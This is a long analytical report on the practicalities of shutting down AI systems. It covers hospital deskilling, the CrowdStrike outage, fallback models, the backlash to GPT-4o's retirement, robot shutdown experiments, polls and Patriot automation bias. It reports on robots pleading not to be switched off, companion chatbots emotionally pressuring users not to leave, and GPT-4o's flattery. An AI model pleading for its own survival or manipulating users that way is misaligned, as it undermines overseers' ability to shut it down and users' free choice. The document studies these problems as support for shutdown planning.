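In a hypothetical hospital department, doctors read 100 scans a day. The hospital buys an AI system that marks suspicious areas, which lets the same doctors read 150, and it starts accepting 150 patients a day. If the government then withdraws the model for three days, the doctors fall 50 scans behind each day, leaving a backlog of 150. If the department can read at most 160 scans a day once the AI returns, it will need 15 days to clear the backlog. In the first week after the purchase, the same order would have caused almost no backlog, because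 the department was still booking 100 patients a day.

The example assumes that the doctors can still read 100 scans a day unaided. If they have lost practice, they may be slower or miss more, and an official weighing a shutdown has to consider missed diagnoses as well as delays. Missed diagnoses are hard to estimate because nobody notices a missed tumour at the time.

Hospitals also eventually retire their older tools, because paying for two systems that do the same job looks wasteful. Restoring an old system could take weeks if its licence has lapsed and the people who maintained it have left. Officials then can't order a two-day stop of the new system as a precaution and expect work to continue on the old one.

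When many organisations buy from the same supplier, one order affects them all, and a hospital can't send its patients to a neighbouring hospital that has the same problem. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, expects small firms to be the most exposed because large ones can afford to use several models. The Pentagon's reliance on Claude shows that armed forces can have this problem too.

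It is hard to say how far businesses have come to depend on AI. Surveys of adoption usually count all the firms that use it, including those that could easily do without it, such as a firm that uses a chatbot to tidy up its e-mails. ITPro cites a July 2026 survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a software company, which found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent Kiteworks had forecast. The company has products to sell, and the figure concerns stopping agents rather than working without them. Still, a firm that has never tested how to shut down an agent has probably not tested how it would work without one.

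### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that doctors get out of practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

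*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, examinations were done with or without AI depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

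Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. In 1,000 examinations, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small or very large. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, which suggests that the doctors mostly missed less dangerous growths.

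The study was observational, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have found less. He also doubted that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether anyone had hurried.

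With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, still below their rate before the software arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI made up for, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they were highest at the start, which often happens when an unusually good period ends, so lost skill may not explain the whole decline.

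### Replies and later studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argued in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter to the journal, that doctors who work with AI shift their attention to other parts of the job. They saw no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended scheduled "AI-off" practice and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without AI. In their reply to these and other critics, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

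Later results have been more reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year, single-centre study of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, which found no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the research team included developers of the AI system, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

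A Norwegian study provided that, at least partly, in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so the table is best read across each row, not down the columns.

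| Share of examinations with a find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians did not measurably improve with the AI, so they had little to lose when they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors did improve, and their performance did not fall below its starting level afterwards. But by then they had been in the study for about 17 months longer, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

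Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two countries differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up completely. Any loss may therefore fade once the AI has gone. If so, the first days after a shutdown would be the most dangerous, because the doctors would have only just stopped using the AI. Nobody has yet measured performance day by day after a withdrawal.

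*Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. This is too little evidence to assume that doctors who use AI become helpless without it. A hospital should still plan for somewhat worse performance at first, and it can estimate the drop by measuring how its own doctors perform on days without AI.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

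An outage in 2024 gives a better idea of how a sudden loss of computers affects many organisations at once. On 19 July the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its protective software to customers' Windows computers, which then crashed. The outage involved neither an AI failure nor an attack. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected computers at 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The damage was widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, according to IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike's outage impact IT teams* (2025).

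CrowdStrike corrected the update after 78 minutes, but by then the computers had crashed. Some recovered after a restart. For the others, a technician had to go to each machine, start it in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the outage's effect on American hospitals by scanning their internet connections from outside. Of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data, 759 showed disruptions. They identified 1,098 affected services, including 239 patient-facing ones, such as access to medical images and health records. Most of the services they timed recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days. The internet scans can't show whether any patients were harmed or whether staff found a way around the problem.

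ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina, had 8,647 crashes among roughly 14,500 devices. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025), an account by its own staff, reports that 729 devices needed repair by hand and that most were working again within 24 hours. The patient records system never went down, partly because the update happened to arrive just after midnight, when few people were working and many servers were idle. Nurses could also use recently issued mobile phones to give medicines when the nearest computer had crashed. Even so, more than two hours passed between the first reports and the call to the executive in charge.

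### Where paper worked

Many services coped because they already had a manual procedure. In England the outage hit EMIS, a records and appointments system that around 60 per cent of general practices (some 3,700) use, according to The Independent's *GPs and pharmacies hit by global IT outage* (2024). The practices fell back on paper records, handwritten prescriptions and the telephone. Care continued as normal in most hospitals, according to a National Health Service statement that CNWL (2024), a London health trust, published that day.

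The Star's *A medical drama unfolded at US hospital* (2024) describes an American hospital where staff were ready to use pen and paper in an outage because the computers also went down during routine updates. The hospital said care remained safe but took longer and was much harder work. Airline staff also checked in some passengers by hand, according to the BBC's *How pen and paper comes to the rescue in an IT crisis*.

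Other services had no working substitute. Emergency operators in New Hampshire could see calls coming in but could not answer them, according to Insurance Journal's *Global IT Crash That Blocked 911 Calls and Grounded Planes Eases* (2024). One English hospital trust had to reschedule cancer patients' radiotherapy, presumably because staff cannot safely plan or deliver it without computers. After the weekend, pharmacies still had a backlog to clear even though their systems were mostly back, according to Community Pharmacy England's *Our response to global IT issues affecting various NHS systems*.

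An AI shutdown should be easier to survive than the 2024 outage in one way, since a developer can switch a model back on centrally without sending technicians to millions of computers. But it could also be worse, because paper forms can't replace a system that makes part of the diagnosis. In 2024 the computers mostly stored and moved information, and doctors still knew how to diagnose patients.

The outage was also short. Dennis and colleagues report that when a cyberattack forces a hospital to use its emergency procedures, the disruption lasts an average of at least 24 days and costs an average of $10 million. Long failures expose dependencies that nobody had thought of. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review published in September 2026, describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because an attack had left it unable to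 prove that its instruments were sterile.

### Falling back on an older model

The simplest remedy is to replace a withdrawn AI model with an older or weaker one that people trust more. The developer would prepare for this in advance, so that when it was ordered to withdraw a model, customers' requests would automatically go to the replacement, with instructions adjusted to suit it. For instance, a model that companies use to watch for hackers might be replaced by its predecessor, with human specialists on call to do what the older model can't.

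Keeping an older model as a fallback needn't cost the developer much. Stopping the newer model frees its chips to run the older one, so the developer mainly has to keep the older model installed, secure and tested. Customers would have to test their own work on both models, which is tedious, and accept poorer results while the stop lasted. They would need people to do any work the older model couldn't.

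Some fallbacks have already worked. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could return to older Claude models, and a month later Hugging Face switched to a model on its own machines to investigate the attack. But neither case was a planned exercise or involved a service that patients' lives depended on.

An older model won't help if it has the same fault that led to the order, or if the developer's whole network is compromised. Security firms therefore advise companies not to depend on one provider. In 2024 the hospital group WakeMed escaped the outage entirely because it did not use CrowdStrike. But a second AI provider means another contract and more testing, and one government may have power over both providers. Customers could avoid that by keeping a model with published weights in reserve, though nobody could recall it if it proved dangerous.

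### Seventy-two hours without AI

Some people who write about AI safety propose a more demanding test, in which an institution would have to run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice. Staff would have to switch the AI off and show that they could keep the work within safe limits, since a written plan would not count as proof. Managers would decide in advance which signs of trouble trigger the shutdown and who may order it. They would record how long staff took to regain manual control and how many errors they made. Afterwards, the AI would only advise until staff had compared its suggestions with their own decisions for a while.

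The proposal resembles how hospitals already prepare for power failures. In the United States and many other countries, they must have backup power, and they test their generators in advance. A generator keeps the AI running when the grid fails, but it doesn't help a hospital whose AI supplier has received a shutdown order. Paper procedures for computer failures are closer to what is needed, but they work only if staff can still do the work the AI has taken over.

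No hospital seems to have published the results of a 72-hour test of this kind. The Norwegian trial is probably the closest equivalent. In it, 13 doctors stopped using their AI for months and kept finding polyps at about their old rate. But the trial covered only one task in a few clinics, where everything else worked normally.

A full test would be disruptive. If a clinic with 400 appointments a day worked 25% more slowly for three days, it would have to postpone 300 appointments. A discussion around a table would be far less disruptive and would reveal some of the gaps, such as a missing telephone number or a junior staff member who has never worked without the AI. It can't show how fast or how accurately people would work, so hospitals would also need real exercises, perhaps in one department at a time.

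Regular practice without AI does some harm to patients, which can be estimated from the Norwegian figures. Less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of colonoscopies with AI, compared with 31.9 per cent before they used it. If they did 50 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, they would therefore miss polyps in about four patients in whom they would have found them with it. Experienced doctors showed no measurable loss in the trial. Practising on simulated examinations would avoid the harm but take staff time.

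Asking every business for this much preparation would be excessive, since most can work more slowly for a few days. Emergency call centres and radiotherapy departments can't, so it would make sense to test them first. Governments that want the power to stop an AI model could require such services to show that they can manage without it, and help to pay for the tests. Officials would then know which services could cope, and for how long, before they ordered a shutdown.

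## Would the public want the switch pulled? GPT-4o, pleading robots and opinion polls

Even if hospitals and banks could manage without an AI system, a government might hesitate to stop one that millions of people liked. The best evidence of how attached people become to a chatbot comes from OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT. This was a commercial decision, not a response to a government order or an emergency, and many users reacted as if they had lost a friend.

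### GPT-4o goes and comes back

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run of any model since the original ChatGPT, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many users liked its warm style, but it sometimes went too far. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily.

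On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and protests, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Within days, paying customers could choose GPT-4o again.

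OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. They were a small part of ChatGPT's users, but they could cancel their paid subscriptions, which probably made OpenAI listen more carefully.

### What the protesters said they had lost

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to the model, 13 per cent described practical dependence on it, and some did both. One user had given the chatbot a name and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who ran a creative business, called the sudden loss a huge blow to the business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people often exaggerate on social media, so these percentages don't measure how the average user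 felt.

Many of the protesters also resented having no say. Among posts that complained of a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. Just over half of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", made such claims, though Lai treats this result as only suggestive because the group is so small. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese-speaking and English-speaking users, contains similar comments. One Japanese user who had cried all morning asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again. An emergency shutdown would also give users no choice, so officials should expect the same complaint even if they have good reasons for the order.

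Wu studied a much larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Wu used another AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

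Only about 2 per cent of the posts were mainly about alternatives, which Wu takes as a sign that the protesters doubted whether anything could replace GPT-4o. That doubt is a problem for fallback plans that rely on switching to another model. A hospital will accept an older model that does the same job somewhat worse, but these users did not want the newer and supposedly better model they had received.

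*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, attributes the protest to grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. Wu's figures suggest that grief is only part of the explanation, because many people gave practical reasons or objected to how OpenAI had treated them.

The same clinical paper reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. The model would not need a plan to survive, because a company that keeps whatever its customers like best could produce the same result by accident. At least one OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, seems to have thought GPT-4o unsafe. In a November 2025 post that Wu quotes, roon called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and added "I hope it dies soon".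 "Insufficiently aligned" means that its behaviour did not match what its developers should want.

### The second removal

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day but gave no absolute number. That share amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day. It was probably higher among people who could choose GPT-4o, since OpenAI had brought the model back for paying customers and most users presumably don't pay.

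OpenAI argued that its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, offered what the protesters had asked for. It said it had improved their personality and their help with creative work, and that users could pick a "Friendly" style or adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. But it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT soon afterwards, on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

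Shortly before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Wu counted more posts around the February date than in August, but this time OpenAI did not give in. The posts then gradually declined.

Even after this, people with some technical skill could still talk to a form of GPT-4o, because OpenAI kept it available through the programming interface that software developers use to build the model into their own products. OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from that interface on 17 February, but an older version from November 2024 remained, according to Wu.

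OpenAI's second attempt worked after most customers had moved to other models, and the company gave the rest two weeks' notice. A government that found a serious danger in a popular model could not wait for users to move or give them two weeks' notice, and would probably face a reaction more like the one in August 2025. Fable 5 was an easier case because it had been on the market for only three days. However, nobody had told GPT-4o's users that keeping it might endanger other people. Some would surely have given it up if they had believed that, but we can't tell from the protest how many.

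### Two experiments on switching off a robot

Experiments with robots test people's reluctance more directly. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, recruited 49 people, mostly from a Dutch technical university, and had usable results from 38. Each participant played Mastermind, a code-breaking game, for eight minutes with the iCat as a partner. The iCat is a 38-centimetre robot that can talk and change its facial expression. Depending on the group, it made clever or poor suggestions, and either asked politely to make them or insisted on its turn. The four groups had between 8 and 11 people each.

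The instructions warned participants that switching off the robot would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, an experimenter told them by walkie-talkie to switch it off, and the robot began pleading to stay on. To switch it off, they had to turn a dial, which slowed the robot's speech until it fell silent. The researchers measured the time from the instruction until the dial reached "off".

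| Average time to switch the robot off | Insistent robot | Polite robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

All 38 participants switched the robot off, but those whose robot had been both clever and polite took almost three times as long as those whose robot had been neither. Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with these results because the groups were small. The times also varied widely within each group.

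The second experiment gave people a real choice. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, analysed data from 85 participants in Germany, nearly all of them students, with an average age of about 23. Each spent around ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Some met a sociable version that joked and talked about its own tastes, and others met a businesslike one. The robot's lines were scripted, and an experimenter in another room chose when it spoke them.

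Afterwards, a voice over the loudspeakers told the participants they could switch off the robot if they liked. The robot then said to 43 of them, "Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was afraid of staying in the dark. It said nothing to the other 42.

Thirteen of the 43 people (30 per cent) who heard the robot object left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. Whether the robot had been sociable or businesslike made no significant difference to their decision. Those who tried to switch it off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds after an objection and 4.7 seconds without one. People hesitated longest, for an average of 14.4 seconds, when a businesslike robot pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea clashed with these participants' impression of the robot as a machine without feelings. The objection did not slow down people with a strong dislike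 of robots.

The researchers asked all 14 people who had left the robot on why they did so, and some gave several reasons. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose. Two wondered whether the robot would keep talking to them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised that it objected.

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably that the Dutch participants received an instruction and the German ones an option, although the robots and the tasks also differed. Other studies that Horstmann and colleagues describe also suggest that instructions matter. In a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, every participant followed orders to give a robot the strongest electric shock, despite showing some compassion for it. In another study, the experimenters told people to smash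 a small robot with a hammer, and everyone did.

This supports OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious agents, which makes a pause the default. A plea is less likely to sway someone who has to follow such a rule than someone who is free to decide whether to stop the agent.

In both experiments, leaving the robot on would have harmed nobody, so people might switch off a dangerous machine more readily. But the participants had known their robots for about ten minutes, while some of GPT-4o's users had talked to it for more than a year.

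The way a machine stops also affects how people feel about it. *It was Tragic* (2025) compared two ways of shutting down a robot. When all its motors cut out at once, most participants thought it had "died", but when it folded slowly inwards, most thought it "went to sleep". A gentler shutdown might make people less reluctant to switch off a robot, though it should not delay an emergency stop.

### Chatbots that discourage people from leaving

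*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested whether chatbots can keep people from ending a conversation. In a May 2025 experiment, participants talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot modelled on popular companion apps and then sent it a farewell message. Some participants, depending on their group, received a reply that put emotional pressure on them to stay.

Harvard's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) covered six tactics that chatbots used when people said goodbye. In some replies, the chatbot said it needed the user or asked why they were leaving. In others, it ignored the farewell or implied that the user needed its permission to leave. All six tactics made people stay longer and exchange more messages than those in the control groups. Some participants felt angry or guilty, and some of the more aggressive replies "creeped out" the people who received them.

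Leaving a chat is a much smaller step than accepting the permanent loss of a chatbot, and no published experiment seems to have tested how people respond when a chatbot they have used for months objects to its own withdrawal. But the researchers found that five of the six companies they studied already used such tactics when people tried to leave a chat. If a company announced the withdrawal of one of these chatbots, similar messages could turn its users against the decision. Developers should train their models not to plead for their own survival. This would take very little effort, and the German experiment suggests that a sentence or two of pleading can sway people.

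### What people tell pollsters

Opinion polls give a very different impression of the public. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Asked about AI development, 48 per cent favoured a pause, 31 per cent wanted development to continue and 22 per cent did not know. Based on how people voted in 2024, 58 per cent of those on the left and 44 per cent of those on the right supported a pause.

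The poll had similar results in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across the six countries, between 45 and 51 per cent favoured a pause, according to a Ukrainian news summary, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). In its paraphrase, one option was that AI is already advanced enough and any further improvement should wait, and the other was that work on more powerful models should continue because they would bring humanity great benefits. Neither option, at least in this paraphrase, mentions switching off an existing system or what respondents would give up if there were a pause.

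The timing of the poll may have raised the figures. Around then, current and former Anthropic employees were warning publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive had just called for slower development. But other polls that month also found a lot of concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

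### Why a pause is easier to support than a shutdown

The Politico poll, which Frazier cites as background to the debate over kill switches, is weak evidence that people would accept the use of one, because a pause in development would leave every existing chatbot running. Many of GPT-4o's defenders could sincerely have supported a pause, since they lost the old model when a newer one arrived.

People also give up nothing by agreeing with a statement in a survey. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to write job applications can favour a pause and still be furious if the chatbot vanishes the night before a deadline. Answers may change when a question mentions something people could lose. In the Politico poll, almost half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

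People who object to a shutdown will also be much louder than those who support it. Suppose a minister withdraws a chatbot with 10 million users to avoid a small chance of disaster. If only one user in a thousand complains, the minister will receive 10,000 angry messages. The people the decision may have saved will hardly write at all, because they can't know that they would have been harmed.

A better poll would name a service that people use and ask whether they would give it up for a month if safety officials thought it had a one per cent chance of causing a disaster. It could repeat the question with different periods and risks. Some people would still overestimate their willingness. A developer could check this by asking volunteers to go without the service for a few days and counting how many came back early.

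Most people would probably accept a short shutdown to avert a danger they understood, but their support might fall quickly if the shutdown lasted weeks and nothing bad seemed to happen. Neither the protests nor the polls can confirm this.

### Blocking a data centre

Senator Bernie Sanders complained in September 2026 that the public had had "virtually no input" into the development of AI. Local planning decisions are one of the few exceptions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes an Associated Press poll in which about 60 per cent of American voters, regardless of party, support limits on new data centres. They worry about local water supplies and the price of electricity. Opposing a data centre is also much easier than giving up a chatbot, because opponents can keep using their chatbots.

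In August 2025, the same week that GPT-4o's users were protesting, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against Project Blue, a large data centre that needed the city's approval to become part of the city and use its water. Many residents had objected to how much water and electricity it would use. But the developer then pursued the project on the same land, outside the city limits.

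A developer can also look for a more welcoming place, as the approval of Project Jade in Wyoming shows. If enough towns refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow the training of larger models. Such a slowdown would be closer to the pause that people support in polls than to a kill switch. Refusals would not help in an emergency, because a council that turns down a new data centre has no control over the models already running in existing ones.

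## Operators who approve what the machine chooses: Patriot missiles and the Lavender list

A soldier who has to approve each shot can stop a machine much more directly than a voter or a town council can, because the soldier is already at the controls and has the authority to refuse. Yet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers operating Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three people. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told a journalist that he had spent about 20 seconds on each person he approved for bombing from a computer-generated list. Official investigations have established most of what happened with the Patriots. The Israeli account comes from unnamed officers, and the Israeli military denies it.

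### From radar track to launch

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how a crew uses it. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew add what they know from other sources, such as where friendly aircraft should be, and check whether their rules allow them to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system launches a missile only if an operator authorises it, so a person is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it launches by itself unless an operator stops it, so the person is only "on the loop". An operator can still abort a missile in flight.

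The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few other objects could confuse it. In a nuclear war, its users would also have tolerated a lot of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary aircraft, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. This changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for crews to manage each step by hand. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on the automatic mode, but says he "got nowhere" with the Army. A specialist who investigated the accidents of 2003 later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

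### One minute over Kuwait

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

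The British investigators found several faults. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, meant to cover missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen. A second, simpler identification code could have saved them, but the Patriot battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew could therefore veto the computer's choice, but they had almost no independent information on which to base that decision.

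The Army had also trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have corrected its mistake by reclassifying the Tornado as the plane's flight path changed. But waiting would have taken courage, because a real missile would have hit them.

### An order to get ready

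After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before the system fired, but the computers stayed in automatic mode.

On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the system would fire as soon as a launcher was available. The system launched a missile with its own seeker, which searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly, The Register (2004) reported.

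The second look was reasonable, but it depended on an officer under pressure remembering how the position of one switch changed what another did. Knight Capital's staff made a similar mistake when they removed the working code from their servers. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The same disagreement about blame arises over autonomous weapons.

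The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that war. The order was effective, but it depended on luck. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to shoot down, and such missiles often arrive before a crew could ask for permission and get an answer.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

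The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the American defence secretary, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". Patriot units fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, destroying eight and probably the ninth. None of the nine did any damage.

Over the same 30 days, the coalition's aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even a very good classifier produces a lot of false alarms. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. If it mistook one in 1,000, it would raise 41, and more than four out of five alarms would be wrong. These error rates are invented, but they show why a crew that has learned to trust every alarm is dangerous when there are many friendly aircraft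 and few enemy missiles. In a heavy missile attack with few aircraft about, the same crew and software might do very well.

The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, and it wanted operators to have more control. It also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had ever got it properly fixed. Patriot was also rather isolated, because the region's air defence systems shared much less information than people tended to assume.

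Hawley doubts that giving people more control is enough. Operators watch a screen for hours while nothing happens, which people do badly. An American general, Michael Vane, described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". American policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but in Hawley's experience developers and users consider this requirement met if "a warm body" is at the controls. He argues that a badly trained crew makes Patriot a fully automated system in practice, whatever mode it is in.

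### Automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In an error of commission, someone acts on the machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a doctor overlooks a growth that the software did not mark. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission. But they had so little evidence against the computer that the excessive trust was more the Army's than theirs.

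A more reliable machine can make the bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made significantly more of these errors when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 500 correct answers in a row is unlikely to look hard at the next one.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) reports what is probably the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to identify aircraft. They gave a first answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experiment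 also varied how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

How people used the algorithm depended heavily on what they already knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly too suspicious of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a superficial knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make them worse at checking a machine, though the survey did not test any course.

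Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft in real life and have no special reason to do it differently from anyone else. But nobody in the survey was tired or frightened, or had only a minute to act before a missile arrived. The curve is useful evidence about how people treat advice, but it doesn't measure how often a real crew would get it wrong.

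### The Lavender list

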